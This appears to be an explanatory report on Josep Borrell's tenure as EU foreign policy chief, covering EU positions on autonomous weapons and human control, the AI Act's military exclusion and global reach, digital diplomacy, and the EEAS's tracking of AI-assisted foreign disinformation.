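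The EU's wording on human control had also softened by then. In the EEAS's *CCW Conference 2024* (2024), a statement from the last month of Borrell's term, EU diplomats asked for "appropriate levels of human control" instead of saying that humans must make the decisions on lethal force. The older wording is difficult to reconcile with a drone that chooses which tank to attack. Under the newer wording, a government could argue that a person kept an appropriate level of control by limiting the drone to a battlefield without civilians.

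### Borrell on the weapons in Ukraine

Borrell wrote about autonomous weapons in autumn 2024 in the EEAS blog post *Defence technologies*. He expected that ground robots "will do everything, from reconnaissance to direct attacks". Russia had already deployed unmanned vehicles that could launch antitank missiles, grenades and drones, while Ukraine had used robots to evacuate casualties and dispose of explosives. A swarm of drones costing €500 each could immobilise a tank. He added that AI "is already used in autonomous weapons" and that it helped drones in Ukraine avoid obstacles and identify potential targets.

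Borrell's Ukrainian example does not show that drones were choosing and attacking targets alone, because software that points out a potential target can leave the decision to a person. Two years later, activists said that armies had deployed drones capable of independent strikes in a few conflicts, but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Borrell was therefore probably right that such weapons were in use.

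He concluded that Europe should invest heavily in AI and drones, and he did not mention human control in the post. Little can be inferred from this omission, because the post was about industry and money, and the EU restated the need for human control in Geneva weeks later, while he was still in office.

### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The AI Act does not apply to systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal, for which Borrell shared formal responsibility, excluded only military systems, and the legislators later widened the exclusion. A product with both civilian and military uses must meet the Act's requirements for its civilian use. If an army passes a military system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

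The legal case for excluding weapons from the Act is strong. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and international humanitarian law already governs lethal force. The Act is mainly a product safety law, and its technical files, conformity checks and public register would be poorly suited to secret weapons.

Critics answer that the exclusion leaves a gap where mistakes can be deadliest. International humanitarian law has no specific rule on autonomy, and the CCW has not produced one. The term "national security" also extends well beyond the battlefield and could cover surveillance of a country's own residents. This objection is harder to answer than the one about weapons, because governments have an interest in interpreting the term broadly. The EU made human control over weapons a condition for money from its defence fund. But if a member state develops an autonomous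 weapon with national funds, neither the fund's rules nor the AI Act requires a human to control it.

### From the Paris declaration to the 2026 Review Conference

After Borrell left office, the EU kept human control at the centre of its position. On 10 February 2025 France hosted a conference on military AI, where a group of governments endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems, a political commitment that does not bind the EU as a whole. The *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, the EU's 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, welcomed the conference and said that humans must always retain judgement and control over the use of force. It also acknowledged that armies want AI partly for its speed, which leaves people less time to exercise control, a difficulty Borrell's blog post had not addressed. Speed could also cause unintended escalation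 if commanders act on an AI system's analysis that is wrong about the other side's intentions.

That October the EU came closer to accepting a ban on some weapons. The EEAS's *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee* (2025) described the two-tier approach as a path to "possible prohibition and regulation" and called for concrete results from the CCW by the end of 2026. It also called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, wording about as flexible as that of 2024.

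The experts had a draft prepared under a Dutch chair. By 4 September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations based on that text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but the convention does not decide by voting.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva in November under the threat of a procedural fight over the EU. Løvold reports that Russia had stalled two related meetings the week before by demanding limits on when observers could speak. Russia was targeting the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Even the United States objected to the Russian conditions.

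Austria, Belgium and Ireland, with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol but failed to secure them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

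The EU got part of what it had asked for. The experts, who previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, must now write the instrument itself, but any single government can still block it in 2028. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged states to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, modelled on the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. A treaty made this way would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. The EU has treated the CCW as the relevant forum since before Borrell took office, and it would have to stop doing so to support such a treaty.

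## European AI rules abroad, digital diplomacy and disinformation

In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, any government could block the rules the EU wanted, but the EU could regulate commercial AI in its own market without other countries' consent. Foreign companies that sold AI systems there would have to comply. Borrell hoped the rules would also spread to other countries. The EU uses the term "digital diplomacy" for the part of its foreign policy that promotes its digital rules, standards and technology abroad.

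### "Our stakes in digital diplomacy"

Borrell began his summer 2023 EEAS blog post, *Our stakes in digital diplomacy*, with how the internet is governed. Companies, technical bodies, civil society and states share the decisions, but Russia and China wanted to give states control. Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, they jointly claimed a "sovereign right to regulate national segments of the Internet". Borrell thought state control would turn the internet into a tool for controlling people, and he feared a "splinternet" with an open part and a state-controlled part.

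He then argued that AI needs rules "accepted and supported by all". He wrote that people used to dismiss European plans for AI rules as the work of bureaucrats who wanted to kill innovation, but that many, even in Silicon Valley, were now waiting for the AI Act. Finally, he argued that Europe could set rules only if it also led in technology. He pointed out that two of the world's five fastest supercomputers were in Finland and Italy, and that European companies made undersea cables and 5G equipment that sold well abroad.

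The argument is weakest on AI rules. The EU wrote the AI Act for its own market, and foreign governments had no vote on it, so it is hardly an example of universally accepted rules. Borrell came close to acknowledging this problem in January 2024, when he said that decisions made in Brussels "reverberate around the world" and that some countries had seen the EU's deforestation law and carbon border levy as protectionism (Borrell (2024), in *Disinformation and Foreign Interference*). He wanted the EU to explain its laws better, which helps if foreigners have misunderstood a law but not if they understand it and object to the cost.

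His evidence that the EU leads in technology is also weak. Supercomputers and cables are strengths, but the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure, according to ECFR's *Control-Alt-Deliver*, a 2024 policy paper.

The post also contains Borrell's clearest reference to the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He wrote that "authoritative voices from inside the tech industry" were warning of "existential risks" and of people being "harmed or killed". He neither endorsed nor disputed these warnings, and concluded only that AI had enormous strategic and security implications. A year later, after his trip to California, he listed the dangers of AI as disinformation, surveillance and the risk of powerful models reaching "malign actors". These are all harms that people do with AI, and he did not mention the risk of people losing control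 of it.

Von der Leyen went further in her State of the Union speech in September 2023, quoting a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Csernatoni (2024) is sceptical of such warnings and asks for more concrete evidence and for attention to whose interests they serve.

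### The "battle of offers"

Borrell thought the EU would need more than rules to win over partner countries. He wrote that the EU was in a "battle of offers" as well as a battle of narratives. A government that needs better internet connections will compare what Europe and China offer to build, at what price and on what conditions. The EU's main offer is Global Gateway, a programme meant to mobilise up to €300 billion for digital and other infrastructure abroad, in competition with China's Belt and Road Initiative.

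In Latin America, for example, the EU offered fibre-optic cables together with a Digital Alliance between the two regions. The cables give governments a practical reason to work with Europe, and the accompanying talks let European officials recommend the EU's rules on data and AI.

ECFR found that this had achieved little by 2024. Most of Global Gateway's leading digital projects paid for connections, and few involved AI or semiconductors, so China could build the more advanced services on basic infrastructure that Europe had financed. A leaked internal review by the Commission concluded that "efforts are spread too thinly across many fronts". Cables and data centres take years to build, so it was early to judge the investment. The shortage of AI projects is a more serious problem for Borrell's argument, because a partner that gets only a cable from Europe may well get its AI, and the accompanying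 standards, from someone else.

### What the foreign ministers decided

The member states had agreed a policy on digital diplomacy a year before the post. In July 2022, Borrell told reporters that digital issues were no longer a subject for engineers but a "battleground of technologies, values and narrative", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council agrees on more concerted European approach to challenges*. In the Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2022), the ministers asked him and the Commission to make digital diplomacy a core part of EU foreign policy. EU diplomats were to promote European digital laws, influence technical standards in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, and keep the internet open. The ministers did not mention AI by name.

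OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, and the ministers mentioned AI repeatedly when they returned to the subject in June 2023. IEU Monitoring (2023) reported that they agreed the EU should help shape the world's digital rules "from GDPR to Artificial Intelligence". (GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) Spreading European AI rules was therefore an agreed EU aim, although the reasoning in Borrell's blog was his own.

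The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2023) are also more practical than the earlier text. The ministers wanted joint positions for UN negotiations on digital policy, more Global Gateway projects, and help for partner countries writing rules on AI and data. They also asked for every EU delegation (the EU's version of an embassy) to have at least one official with digital expertise within two years. In 2024, ECFR still found that delegations lacked resources and that rivalries within the Commission were holding the work back.

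Some of the confusion arose because the EU had one network of diplomats for cyber security and another for digital policy. Digital Watch's *EU Council Conclusions on digital diplomacy* recommended merging them, as the United States had done. In 2023 the ministers kept both and asked them to coordinate better.

### The San Francisco office

The EU opened an office in San Francisco on 1 September 2022. Its staff were to promote European standards, technologies and regulation, and to build contacts with companies, politicians and civil society, according to the EEAS's *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022). The office reports to the EU delegation in Washington and coordinates with headquarters in Brussels. It initially shared rooms with the Irish consulate. Its first head was Gerard de Graaf, a Commission official who had worked on the EU's laws for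 large online platforms.

Borrell later wrote that technology leaders' awareness of the dangers of AI had prompted the EU to set up the office. The 2022 announcement gives a different reason, a commitment at the 2021 EU-US summit to cooperate more closely on technology.

The public record of the office's work consists mainly of events. The EEAS website describes a series of talks called "Brussels to the Bay", including sessions on competition law and cyber security in early 2026. When the President of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, visited in May 2026, about 100 European founders, investors and other professionals met her. By the office's own account, many of them named access to finance and the fragmented market as the main obstacles to building companies in Europe. That fits Borrell's view that Europe's problem is capital more than regulation.

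The website does not identify any American law or company policy that changed because of the office. Such influence would be hard to trace, because legislators have little reason to credit a diplomat for an idea. ECFR criticised the office after finding that its head kept in touch with the large American technology companies but had few links to the EU's technology partnerships elsewhere.

### The Brussels effect and the AI Act

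Borrell's hopes for the AI Act depended on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect, the EU's power to regulate markets around the world by regulating its own. Companies may apply European rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several, and foreign legislators may copy the rules because they already exist and seem to work. The EU's data protection law spread in both ways and became the usual benchmark for privacy rules.

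The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk ones, such as software that helps select job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems face few new duties, but separate rules cover the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

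The best argument for a Brussels effect on AI is that training a general-purpose model is so expensive that a developer would rather document and test a single model to European standards than train another for the rest of the world. Csernatoni accepts that parts of the Act may have considerable influence on global markets, but she doubts Europe alone can set a comprehensive standard. Other governments and international bodies have been writing their own principles, and the EU lacks the technology companies and investment that would give its rules more weight.

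ECFR adds that the United States, Britain and Japan chose other approaches to encourage innovation, and that poorer countries may lack the officials to run such a complicated law. Companies can also withhold products from the EU instead of complying everywhere, as Meta and Apple did with some AI products because they were unsure what the EU's rules required. If companies can cheaply switch a feature off for European users, the rest of the world gets the product without the European rules, and the first form of the Brussels effect fails.

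The Act's timetable has also weakened its value as a model. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. No company had yet had to comply with these duties, so foreign legislators could not learn from how they worked in practice.

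### What Borrell heard in California

In the EEAS post *Three lessons from California*, Borrell reported in May 2024 that Californian legislators and technology leaders broadly welcomed European regulation. He wrote that the legislators were keen to align their laws with the AI Act. He thought European rules could then spread to other American states, which often follow California, even if the federal government did nothing.

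Borrell's evidence came from his own meetings, and he did not name the executives who had praised the Act. Executives have reasons to be polite when they meet the EU's chief diplomat. They may also have meant only that they accepted the need for some rules, not that they supported this particular law.

California's legislators did pass AI bills, but the state has no equivalent of the AI Act as a whole. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta had opposed it. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The AI Act has similar requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models, so Borrell was partly right about the direction. But California's legislators had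 their own reasons to regulate an industry based in their state.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. Signing shows that a company is willing to comply in Europe, which falls short of the welcome Borrell described.

The US government has become openly hostile to European-style digital rules. Vice-President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December 2025 Trump also ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. This threatens the spread of European-style rules to the US through California law, which Borrell had counted on.

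European officials have changed their message too. In April 2026, Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, told an audience at the EU office in San Francisco that Europe was simplifying its digital rules to encourage innovation. He mentioned changes to clarify how the data protection law applies to AI.

### The United Nations, the Council of Europe and the 2025 strategy

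At the UN, the EU under Borrell concentrated on the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital policy. EU member states wanted it to protect human rights online and to prevent governments from having sole control of the internet. The UN's members adopted the compact in September 2024 and agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. None of this binds a government to regulate AI as the EU does. In his 2023 post, Borrell was also encouraged by the American decision to rejoin UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which has issued recommendations on the ethics of AI. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave again.

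The Commission negotiated for the EU on an AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members. Csernatoni reported in early 2024 that the Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act as closely as possible and was preparing to resist an American-led attempt to exempt private companies unless a government chose to include them. Like the United States, however, the Commission wanted leeway for national security.

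The treaty opened for signature that September, and both the EU and the United States signed it. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks in another way. The EU therefore prevented a complete exemption but did not get its own rules into the treaty.

In June 2025, after Borrell had left, the Commission and Kallas presented a new international digital strategy. According to the EEAS's *The European Union sets out its International Digital Strategy*, they kept the aim of a "rules-based global digital order" and the network of partnerships, and planned a "Tech Business Offer" combining public and private European investment abroad, including in AI computing centres. Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, saw a shift from values towards security and competition, with less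 emphasis on spreading European regulation. The strategy thus continues Borrell's battle of offers more clearly than his hopes for the Brussels effect.

### Disinformation and the use of AI

Borrell worked on disinformation throughout his term and had more direct control over this work, because the EEAS has its own disinformation team. In his written answers to Parliament in 2019, he called disinformation a threat to democracy and said that foreign states often spread it in cooperation with people inside the country they target. He wanted faster exposure of such campaigns, support for independent journalism and clearer rules for online platforms, including on how they use algorithms, but he did not mention AI.

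The EEAS later adopted the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for coordinated, deceptive attempts by foreign actors to influence public debate. Borrell launched its first FIMI report in February 2023. In his speech, *Disinformation*, Borrell (2023) said that Russia was using "cheap technologies to fabricate false images and videos", but again he did not mention AI. By January 2024, when he launched the second report, AI had become one of his main worries. He said it had made false content much cheaper to produce and harder to detect, in a year when about half the world's adults could vote.

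Borrell's main example that day, a disinformation campaign in Paris, did not depend on AI. In October 2023, Parisians found some 250 blue Stars of David painted on buildings. Commentators blamed Muslims, and more than 1,000 automated accounts spread the images in over 2,500 posts. The French agency Viginum traced the campaign to Russia and shared its findings through the Rapid Alert System, which connects EU governments and institutions. Borrell called this system part of his legacy and said it had begun with his mandate, but in his answers from 2019 he had described it as already existing.

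EEAS analysts monitor websites and social media and record cases where they find an intent to deceive. Their first report used a pilot sample of 100 incidents, which was not meant as an overview of the problem, according to EUvsDisinfo's *1st EEAS Report on Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Threats* (2023). Russian actors were involved in 88 of them and Chinese actors in 17, including five in which the two operated together, EU Neighbours East reported. The second report, by the EEAS (2024), covered a full year. The third covered 505 incidents and about 38,000 channels in 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo. In its newest report, the EEAS (2026) counts 540 incidents and says that AI has gone from experimental to routine use.

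| Period | Incidents | Channels | Incidents using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to early December 2022 | 100 | – | – | EU Neighbours East |
| December 2022 to November 2023 | 750 | 4,000 | – | EEAS; Borrell |
| November 2023 to November 2024 | 505 | 38,000 | about 41 to 57 (calculated) | EUvsDisinfo; Odessa Journal |
| 2025 | 540 | 10,500 | 147 | EEAS; Odessa Journal |

The number of AI cases comes from Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe*, which describes the rise both as a 259% increase and as nearly a tripling. AI featured in 27% of the incidents in 2025, compared with roughly 8% or 11% in 2024, depending on which description is right. Borrell's warning of January 2024 has held up well. Kallas also warns that operators flood the internet with false claims so that chatbots will repeat them, a danger Borrell did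 not mention.

The totals are much weaker evidence that manipulation is growing. The EEAS warns that its sample is selective and that it does not monitor every region or language. Analysts may also have become better at recognising AI, which would account for part of the increase. The totals also count every incident equally, regardless of how many people believed it.

### The free speech objection

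Officials who decide which foreign messages are manipulative may end up suppressing opinions they dislike. The EEAS itself describes FIMI as "mostly non-illegal" behaviour. In Munich in February 2025, Vance accused European governments of using the word "disinformation" to silence views they opposed.

In 2023 Borrell defended the EU's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik by saying that "we are just protecting the freedom of expression". The Kremlin controls these outlets and had used them to justify an invasion, which is a serious reason to restrict them. But Borrell's defence is incomplete, because the ban also stops Europeans from seeing whatever accurate reports and lawful opinions the outlets publish. That limits free expression even if the ban is right.

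His answer in 2024 was more careful. He said that the EU could not create a "Ministry of Truth", pointed out that authoritarian governments use disinformation laws against dissidents, and asked where checking the quality of information ends and censorship begins. But earlier in the same speech he had complained that meat is certified as safe to eat while information has no label to show that it is true, though somebody would have to issue such a label.

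The EEAS's definition of FIMI offers a better defence than either answer. Under it, analysts are supposed to look for deceptive conduct, such as networks of fake accounts or copies of real news sites, regardless of the opinion being spread. Exposing a fake account lets readers know who is speaking and leaves them free to agree. This defence covers most of what the EEAS does itself, but not the ban on RT and Sputnik, which applies to everything the two outlets publish.
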